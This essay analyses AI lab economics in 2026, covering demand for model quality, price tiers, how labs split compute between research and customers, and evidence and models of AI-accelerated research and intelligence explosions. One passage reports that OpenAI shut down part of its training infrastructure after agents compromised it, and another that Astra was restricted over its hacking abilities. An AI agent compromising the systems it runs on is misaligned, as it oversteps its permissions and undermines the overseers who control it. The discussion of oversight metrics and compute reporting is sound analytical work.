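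Individual teams' costs per token also moved a lot in both directions, which the average doesn't show. A quarter of the teams that Vercel followed cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and most of them had been paying well above the average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more than before, and most of them had been paying less than the average. The typical team's cost fell by 2.9%. Companies seem to have been learning which jobs need a good model, and this lowers the labs' revenue from some customers and raises it from others.

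### Prices at the top of the market

If buyers always want the best, the price of the best should stay high while older abilities get cheaper. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tested this with 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, taken from developers' price pages, OpenRouter and industry reports. Du, an economist at Wuhan University with no evident stake in the result, sorted the models into three tiers and estimated how long prices in each tier took to halve.

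| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Share of the variation in price that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | No clear trend (3.59 years) | 3% |

The definition of the tiers nearly guarantees this result, so it supports unlimited demand less strongly than it appears to. A flagship whose price drops from $8 to $3 leaves the flagship tier, so its price cut can't lower the tier's average. Du also applies the tier limits loosely. The study's main example of a falling middle-tier price is the drop from GPT-4 at $30 in 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in 2025, but the study also lists GPT-4 as a flagship.

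A better test would track the price of the best model available at each date. The drop from $30 for GPT-4 to $10 for GPT-6 Astra suggests that this price has declined, but list prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of a finished job.

The prices customers actually pay are more informative. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price on OpenRouter stayed fairly steady through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over two years, the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality had fallen by a factor of about a thousand. Customers could have kept nearly all of that saving, but they spent it on better models. This is the best evidence from any marketplace that people will keep paying for quality.

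Most usage did not go to the best models. In December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7 on an index that combines several tests, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. The steady prices of 2025 may not last either. Companies in Ramp's data paid 41% less per token in September 2026 than in March.

### How fast willingness to pay flattens

None of these studies estimates how much more buyers would pay if models kept improving. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, write down what such an estimate would look like. Their demand function gives the price p at which a lab can sell t tokens from a model of quality q:

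p = ω · f(q) − δ · t

The constant δ sets how much the price must fall to sell more tokens, and ω converts quality into dollars. The function f(q) describes how willingness to pay rises with quality. Hao and Merrill derive it by assuming that each potential customer needs a minimum quality and has no use for anything worse. The number of customers whose minimum lies near q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ), and the highest price a lab can charge is proportional to the number of customers whose minimum the model meets. Adding them up from a quality of 1 gives:

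f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

When γ is zero, this becomes the natural logarithm of q. A high γ means that most customers have modest needs and few are waiting for something much better. The table shows how much f(q) rises each time quality doubles.

| γ | Quality from 1 to 2 | Quality from 2 to 4 | Quality from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.77 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 2.66 |
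| −1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

In this model, demand for quality is unlimited if γ is zero or below, because willingness to pay then has no ceiling. If γ is above zero, willingness to pay approaches a ceiling of ω/γ, and eventually even a huge improvement is worth almost nothing to buyers.

Even unlimited demand wouldn't make every improvement profitable. In the model, quality grows roughly as the 0.3 power of both network size and the amount of training data. Doubling quality takes about ten times as large a network and ten times as much data, and so about a hundred times as much training compute.

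Hao and Merrill find that if γ is zero, the labs are already spending more on training than would maximise profit. The labs' spending makes sense only if γ is about −0.77, which means that willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. Hao and Merrill got this figure by assuming that the labs' spending is right and working backwards, so it isn't a measurement of demand and can't be evidence that the spending is right. They also treat the lab as a monopolist, but a lab with competitors can't charge everything that a better model is worth.

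Data on what jobs require would give a real estimate of γ. In the model, the number of customers gained when quality doubles changes by a factor of 2^(−γ) from one doubling to the next. Suppose raising quality from 1 to 2 makes 1,000 jobs possible. If raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 600 more, γ is about 0.74 and demand has a ceiling. If it adds 1,700, γ is about −0.77.

Selland proposes an experiment that would supply such counts. It would run each of a set of real business tasks, such as extracting fields from documents, on a range of models to find the cheapest one that meets a standard fixed in advance. Estimating γ would also require including jobs that no current model can do and weighting each job by what its owner would pay. The model that uses γ gives every customer equal value, but one drug company with a hard problem may be worth more than a million people planning holidays.

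Researchers also have no agreed scale for saying that one model is twice as good as another. Hao and Merrill measure quality by how well a model predicts text, a result that labs rarely publish for their best models. Demirer and colleagues warn that a one-point gain on a test index may be worth more at one level of the index than at another.

A lab could avoid much of this difficulty by offering randomly chosen customers different models at different prices and recording what they bought. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough customers to do it. If they have run such tests, they have not published the results.

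### What Anthropic's revenue adds

The marketplaces cover only a small part of what the labs sell. OpenRouter was processing 124 trillion tokens a week in September. The assumed prices imply an average of about 90 cents per million tokens, so that traffic was worth about $5.8 billion a year across all labs. Sacra estimated that Anthropic alone was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year in October.

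Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters as customers bought much more. Its spending on compute and infrastructure grew by about 77%, partly because of the expensive short-term contracts, so revenue per dollar of that spending fell from about $2.08 to $1.72.

Growth then seems to have slowed. Sacra's October figure is about 18% above the third-quarter average, which is a pace of about 28% a quarter, measured from mid-quarter to mid-October. The comparison is rough, but it fits Dylan Patel's observation that Anthropic was growing more slowly than in early 2026.

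The slowdown would suggest that demand has a limit only if customers were cutting back on frontier models altogether, rather than switching to OpenAI or buying less because Anthropic had less to sell. Ramp's August figures are the main evidence for this.

Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. This could help settle the elasticity question, depending on how the company calculated the figure. If Anthropic accounted for the extra tokens customers bought because of the lower prices, elasticity was below one. If it just applied the old prices to the tokens it sold, the figure provides no evidence about elasticity.

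Anthropic's revenue is also unevenly spread, even among its 11,900 large customers. If those customers again provided 74% of revenue in the third quarter, and the five largest provided about 25%, then those five paid an average of about $850 million each and the rest about $700,000 each. Losing one of the five would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about as much as losing 1,200 of the others.

Of the three meanings of unlimited demand, the claim about capacity has the most support. In 2026, Anthropic brought a large amount of new compute online and found buyers for what it chose to sell, at prices well above cost. But this evidence comes from a period of shortage, and the return on each dollar of compute fell, as one would expect if the best customers had come first.

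The claim about elasticity has much weaker support. The most careful estimates are close to 1, and the higher figure for Terra describes a single new model that had been on sale for a few weeks. If elasticity were 1, total spending would stay level as prices fell, so the labs' rapid growth would have to come mostly from customers finding new uses. The labs as a group could also hold compute back for research and lose little revenue.

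Demand for quality looks strong in coding and uneven elsewhere. Vercel's customers could have run their coding agents on DeepSeek for a small fraction of the price, but more than 80% of their spending on those agents went to Anthropic. Outside coding, most work now uses models well below the frontier. Nobody has measured whether the jobs that today's best models can't do are numerous or valuable enough to keep raising what customers will pay.

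## How much of the frontier the labs use today

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that by mid-August the median person in the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI valued the tokens at its API prices, so an outside customer would have paid roughly the same amounts.

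Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. SemiAnalysis, an unusually heavy user, was spending about $78,000 per employee. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost a little under half the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, which Epoch AI puts at about $350,000. OpenAI's real cost is probably much lower, but the company hasn't disclosed it, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out.

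Most of this use is new. The investor Tunguz (2026) put the median researcher's spending in late March at $14 a day, so it rose more than 40-fold in under five months. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median active user in research produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. A median can rise this fast when ordinary staff go from trying agents to relying on them. Total use may have grown more slowly, because the heaviest users started earlier.

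### Hours, tasks and experiments

OpenAI also added up how long its research agents ran and divided the total by eight hours to get "agent-workdays". In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'.

The ratio is nearly 25 hours of agent time per person per working day, about as much as one agent running day and night. Many researchers run several agents at once, and OpenAI's count of simultaneous agents includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of its task.

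*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the ratio as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night making a discovery.

OpenAI's data on finished tasks are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

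OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably favours work with a clear right answer, such as fixing a bug, over open-ended research. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The drop is modest evidence that agents were solving real problems, since researchers who still needed help had no obvious reason to stay away.

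OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest. Its definition of a researcher includes people who build research infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most, but not all, of these researchers' agent use.

### What the agents cost

The $600 and $7,000 figures cover the tokens that agents use to read, write code and analyse results, but not the chips that run the resulting experiments. If an agent uses $50 of tokens to prepare a training experiment that uses $5,000 of chip time, the figures include only the $50.

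OpenAI did not publish the total or the number of researchers. It is reasonable to assume that 1,000 researchers use an average of $2,000 a day at list prices, 250 days a year, which comes to $0.5 billion a year. The average must be well above the median because a few people use far more than the rest.

The lowest average consistent with OpenAI's figures is about $940. For the average to be that low, half the researchers would have to use nothing, the next 40% $600 each and the top tenth $7,000 each. A lognormal distribution, which is commonly used to model quantities with a few very large values, gives an average of about $3,800. The table compares the yearly totals with OpenAI's revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts that revenue at an annual rate of just over $40 billion in August.

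| Average use per researcher per day | Yearly total for 1,000 researchers | Share of $40 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $940 (minimum) | $0.24 billion | 0.6% |
| $2,000 (assumption) | $0.50 billion | 1.3% |
| $3,800 (lognormal) | $0.95 billion | 2.4% |

The agents' bill is also small compared with the cost of research compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel said OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of compute and would end it with more than 5. If it had 3.5 gigawatts in August and paid $12.5 million per megawatt per year, its compute cost about $44 billion a year. Patel estimates that half of a typical lab's compute goes to research. For OpenAI, that would be 1,750 megawatts, or about $22 billion a year.

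A lab that earns $35 million per megawatt would need about 14 megawatts to produce $0.5 billion worth of tokens, and renting that capacity would cost about $180 million. So agents' tokens would take up less than 1% of OpenAI's research compute. Those tokens cost OpenAI $0.5 billion in lost sales if customers are waiting for capacity, but about $180 million or less if OpenAI has spare chips.

On these assumptions, OpenAI's customers were competing for chips mainly with experiments and training. That could change quickly. Another 40-fold rise in agent use would bring the yearly total to $20 billion at list prices and require about 570 megawatts, a third of the assumed research compute. Growth from such a low base seldom continues at the same rate, but even a tenfold rise would make agents a noticeable expense.

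Anthropic's figures suggest that its agents already take a larger share. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where compute goes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of the company's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July.

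The two labs may be counting different things. EconoTimes doesn't specify whether Anthropic's 12% includes the experiments that agents launch. If it does, it would naturally be much higher than a figure for tokens alone. If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, AI-driven work uses about 8% of the total, still far less than customers use.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is from August and measures how much of the work AI directs, so it can't be compared directly with the share of compute.

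### How the labs divide their compute

Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a typical lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models themselves and 40% for inference. He gave no source there, but other estimates support part of this split. His figures imply that about a sixth of research and development compute goes to developing the final model, and Denain and Wu estimated about a tenth for OpenAI in 2024.

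The split also has no obvious place for the labs' own agents. Adding their inference to the 40% would overstate what customers receive.

Anthropic's stock market filing gives firmer totals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025. Downing reports that most of the compute spending went to research and development, and an estimated third or less to serving customers.

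Serving customers took at most a third of the total, or just under $3 billion, and brought in $16.3 billion. Each dollar spent on serving therefore brought in at least $5.46, more than the $4.30 for the third quarter if customers used 40% of Anthropic's compute. Research and development took at least half of the total, or about $4.5 billion. It would have taken about $6 billion if customers used a full third and it received the rest.

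Downing's third and Patel's 40% may be closer than they look. Amazon serves Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting models, and keeps part of the revenue. Patel counts the hardware Amazon uses for this as Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic records Amazon's part of the revenue separately from its own compute spending, customers will account for a smaller share of that spending than of the chips running Claude.

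OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 are less useful here because the cost total doesn't separate research from serving. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. OpenAI was spending $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for much of the research that year. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, nearly covered its operating costs in the first half of 2026.

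### Whether the customers' share is falling

No published series directly tracks the customers' share of a lab's compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, Patel said that share had been falling for about three months, but he inferred this from Anthropic's slowing revenue growth.

TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. As a rough check, the table combines those percentages with the first-half totals and the revenue figures that Rijo reports. It assumes that serving customers always costs 18 cents per dollar of revenue, which is the first-half figure if customers used exactly a third of the compute.

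| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Implied spending on customers | Implied customer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 25% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $2.1 billion | 38% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |

This fits Patel's account, in which customers' share rose early in the year and then fell. But $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went on expensive short-term compute, so Anthropic's bill grew faster than its supply of chips.

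If short-term compute cost one and a half times the normal price, the $5.0 billion spent on it bought what $3.3 billion would have bought on long contracts. At normal prices, the quarter's compute would then have cost $8.2 billion, and customers' share would have been 38%, the same as in the second quarter. If short-term compute cost twice the normal price, their share would have risen to 42%. Paying double is plausible, since SpaceX charged roughly two to three times the usual rent.

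Anthropic's price cuts also mean the table probably understates the customers' share in the third quarter, since each dollar of revenue required more tokens. More efficient software would have the opposite effect. The accounts are therefore consistent with a falling, steady or rising share. Spending on customers rose every quarter under the table's assumption, so even a falling share would not have meant less compute for them.

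In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a reporting system that would produce the missing data. Each company would record the chip-hours used by every workload, label each workload as research and development, inference for customers, internal inference or another category, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show whether labs were moving compute away from customers.

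Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures such as compute from inside the company. A single week in July is too short to establish a trend.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

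An interruption at OpenAI in August is a rare example of what a lab does with research compute it can't use as planned. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure research environments because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline, according to OpenAI.

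These percentages imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. For every 1,000 chips originally used in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, Astra's use fell from about 255 to 104, while the other models' use rose from about 745 to 873. The total fell by only 23 chips, or about 2%.

OpenAI's researchers evidently had other work that could use the chips at short notice, and colleagues also reported finding new uses for compute that the restrictions had freed. Patel observes that labs struggle to use more than a small part of their compute on a single training run, but a limit on one project doesn't leave chips idle if dozens of smaller experiments are waiting.

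Some of the 17.2% increase in work on other models may have been a return to normal rather than a response to the restriction. OpenAI had shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after agents compromised it, and teams were still adapting to the new security rules in August. The period before 7 August is also a poor guide to how much compute Astra would normally use, because most of its reinforcement learning then was to test safety and security improvements.

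The substitution also doesn't show that research is worth more than sales. Once a lab has committed to paying for chips, running any experiment with some value is better than leaving the chips idle. Even if the next-best experiments were worth $5 million per megawatt a year and customers would have paid $35 million, researchers would still use any chips the lab didn't offer to customers.

A better test would be whether OpenAI moved the freed chips to customers. It could have moved very few from the workloads it analysed, because the total compute they used barely changed. But one week may be too short to move chips between research and sales, and OpenAI may not have had enough customers willing to pay a good price. The episode therefore supports the claim that labs can find internal uses for their compute, but not Patel's stronger claim that those uses will be worth more than selling it.

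### Using Astra before anyone else

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, called the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, in a post on 5 September (reproduced by the newsletter writer Liberty, 2026, in *Living One Model Ahead*). Productivity rose so much, Sottiaux wrote, that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months and would release the results at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

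Sottiaux is well placed to know this, but also had a reason to exaggerate, because OpenAI had just started selling Astra, and Codex is one of the main ways customers use its models. Outsiders can check what OpenAI released at DevDay, but not the original schedule, or how much of the time saved came from using Astra rather than from assigning more people to those projects. It's also unclear how many products "some of our plans" refers to.

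The claim also seems to conflict with Patel's remark in August that few of OpenAI's staff had Astra. Both could be right if the Codex team had access but most other employees did not, or if OpenAI widened access after Patel spoke. A few teams with a much better model could get a lot done while using very little of the company's compute.

Sottiaux was describing faster development of products that customers would eventually be able to use. This is closer to Kantrowitz's idea of a lab using a private model to build better products than to Patel's prediction that research will take compute away from customers. OpenAI kept the model to itself for a few months, then sold both the model and the products it had built with it.

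Liberty also gives an example that is easier to measure than a change of schedule. OpenAI used Codex with Astra to write software for Jalapeño, a chip it had designed with help from its own models. The AI-written software ran selected parts of one of OpenAI's open-weight models 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as software written by human experts. If OpenAI got similar speedups on the models it sells, using Astra internally would leave it more capacity for customers.

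## Whether AI-driven research pays enough to displace customers

Agents do a growing share of the thinking in AI research, according to OpenAI's usage data, but testing ideas still takes chips. Better thinking can replace some of that testing, since a careful researcher may learn from one small experiment what would take a careless one twenty large experiments. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and nobody can tell which without running the large experiment. How much a lab gains from using agents as researchers and how badly it then wants more chips depend on how well thinking can replace compute.

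### Combining thinking and compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. It raises each input to a power that depends on σ, takes a weighted average, and then reverses the power:

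F = [γ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is research output, K is compute, L is thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1 − γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

With equal weights and one unit of each input, output is 1. Suppose thinking then increases tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the inner power is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If σ is 2, the inner power is one half and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

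The value of one more unit of compute is γ · (F/K)^(1/σ), which starts at 0.5 in both cases. With ten times the thinking, it rises to 1.65 if σ is 0.5, but only to 1.04 if σ is 2. The table shows output and the value of extra compute as multiples of their starting levels.

| Elasticity | Output, 10 times the thinking | Value of extra compute | Output, 100 times the thinking | Value of extra compute |
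|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 30 | 5.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research output can at most double, however much thinking the lab adds. That makes runaway progress less likely. But the added thinking leaves the lab with many untested ideas, and each extra chip lets it test more of them, so a compute bottleneck can make a lab more eager to keep its chips. Once the lab has more than about 44 times the thinking, however, an extra chip is worth more at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5.

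Customers will also pay more for a better model. Suppose the last megawatt is worth $20 million a year to a lab whether it goes to research or to customers, and a new model then multiplies the lab's thinking by ten. The last megawatt of research is now worth $66 million a year if σ is 0.5 and $42 million if σ is 2. If the new model also triples what customers pay, to $60 million, the lab should move chips to research when σ is 0.5 and to customers when σ is 2.

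### What ten years of lab spending show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of four labs between 2014 and 2024, comparing each lab's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind for the whole period, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

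Two versions of the formula gave opposite answers. With plain compute as the input, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought a great deal more of it per head. If compute had been a poor substitute for researchers, labs would have bought only a little more and spent a growing share of their budgets on staff.

The other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than compute prices fell. If chip time becomes ten times cheaper but a frontier model needs 1,000 times as much of it, one full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. The labs kept paying, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with cheaper thinking. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity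 of substitution can't be negative, so the estimate is effectively zero, which means no substitution.

There isn't enough data to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every lab and every year. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 was about nine times as large as its final training runs. The error would change the elasticity only if the true ratio shifted over the decade, not if the assumed ratio was off by the same factor throughout.

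The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and thinking complements. The lower estimate stayed near or below zero in every check. Adding the size of the largest models to the analysis made a large difference, which supports the lower estimate because it should have made none if plain compute were the right input.

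Neither estimate covers a period when AI did much of the research. The study also treats all labour as the same, so it can't show whether a much faster or smarter researcher would need fewer experiments.

Later work has refined the question more than it has answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute used to run experiments, to run AI researchers and to train new models. A shortage of any of these could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the replacement of human thinking by AI thinking and leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

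### When research speeds itself up

A lab would have most to gain from keeping its chips if each improvement made the next one come faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a standard equation for this:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models software research in which AI does all the labour. The amount of research labour, E, equals the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by the quality of the software, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to C^λ · A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra labour helps when many researchers work in parallel and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

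Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.3, software that is ten times better improves twice as fast as before. If β is 0.8, it improves only 63% as fast, even with no people left in the loop. In both cases, doubling compute, C, raises the growth rate by 52%.

This version leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu include them and find that if σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, runaway progress is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this condition implausible, because human researchers could then have caused runaway progress by themselves.

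A lab may be able to get around the bottleneck if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. It can then run more experiments on the same chips, and both inputs grow together. This works best if the lab keeps testing models of the same ability. If it uses every saving to train a larger model, each full-size experiment takes as much compute as before.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

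METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has looked for this acceleration at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

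METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

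Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the rise seen in public models alone could be a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

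Scores have been rising faster, but the cause is a matter of judgement. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers.

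Anthropic's statements about its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress changed during the autumn. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"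 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic based its November statement that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and its expectations, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report makes it plausible that AI has doubled the pace of progress, but the public evidence is also consistent with a speedup of 50% or less.

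### Whether compute did some of the work

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that AI probably caused less of the acceleration. Even if training compute grew no faster than usual, Anthropic may have given its researchers more compute for experiments. It would have had a strong incentive to do so, because AI-assisted researchers have more ideas to test. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

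Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If, for example, labour and research compute both double beyond their usual growth, progress doubles, whereas doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. But if the lab bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI also caused the rest of the gain.

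Regardless of who gets the credit, a lab would behave this way if better AI made it want more research compute. But customers didn't necessarily lose any, because Anthropic was also buying far more compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

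The growth also makes it hard to infer σ from METR's result. With equal weights, fixed compute and an elasticity of 0.5, AI could at most have doubled research output. Anthropic's compute was not fixed, so even a large acceleration is compatible with a severe bottleneck.

### How much faster the researchers are

If compute limits research, a lab's researchers have to speed up by much more than its overall progress does. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress with the same compute takes 3.5 times as much labour.

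Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic report, thinks doubling overall progress takes even more labour. A model's ability depends on both training compute and software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to rise about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

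Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which seems to support Cotra's tenfold figure, but such reports have been unreliable. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it actually made their work about 1.55 times as fast. Cotra's figure was derived by working backwards from METR's estimate, so it isn't independent evidence either.

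Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from code output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as it did from 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of contributors' time and AI helped with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that research output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that this answer hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's job, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code, which freed a lot of time for their other work. If it is a good substitute, they must have moved much of their time into coding, so a smaller gain in speed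 explains the same amount of code.

This elasticity is between two kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether thinking can replace compute. Eight times as much code may also contain much less than eight times as much useful work. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the gain falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa takes the 1.83 figure from an uncertain early-2025 experiment. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is 2.5, which by Greenblatt's formula makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa wrote in July, before the later models that METR examined, and says others at METR disagree.

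### Why full automation could take much longer

People still make many of the decisions about what to research. To test whether Claude could make them, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The AI therefore still benefits from having a good researcher in charge, because it seldom improves on good decisions.

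In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

If research paid off only in 2040, a lab that wanted a 20% yearly return would need about $13 that year for every dollar of sales it gave up in 2026. A board would be unlikely to turn away customers on those terms. But AI-assisted research also produces better models that the lab can sell before full automation. Erdil's forecast therefore weakens the argument for giving up sales to win a race that is nearly over, but not the ordinary reasons for doing research.

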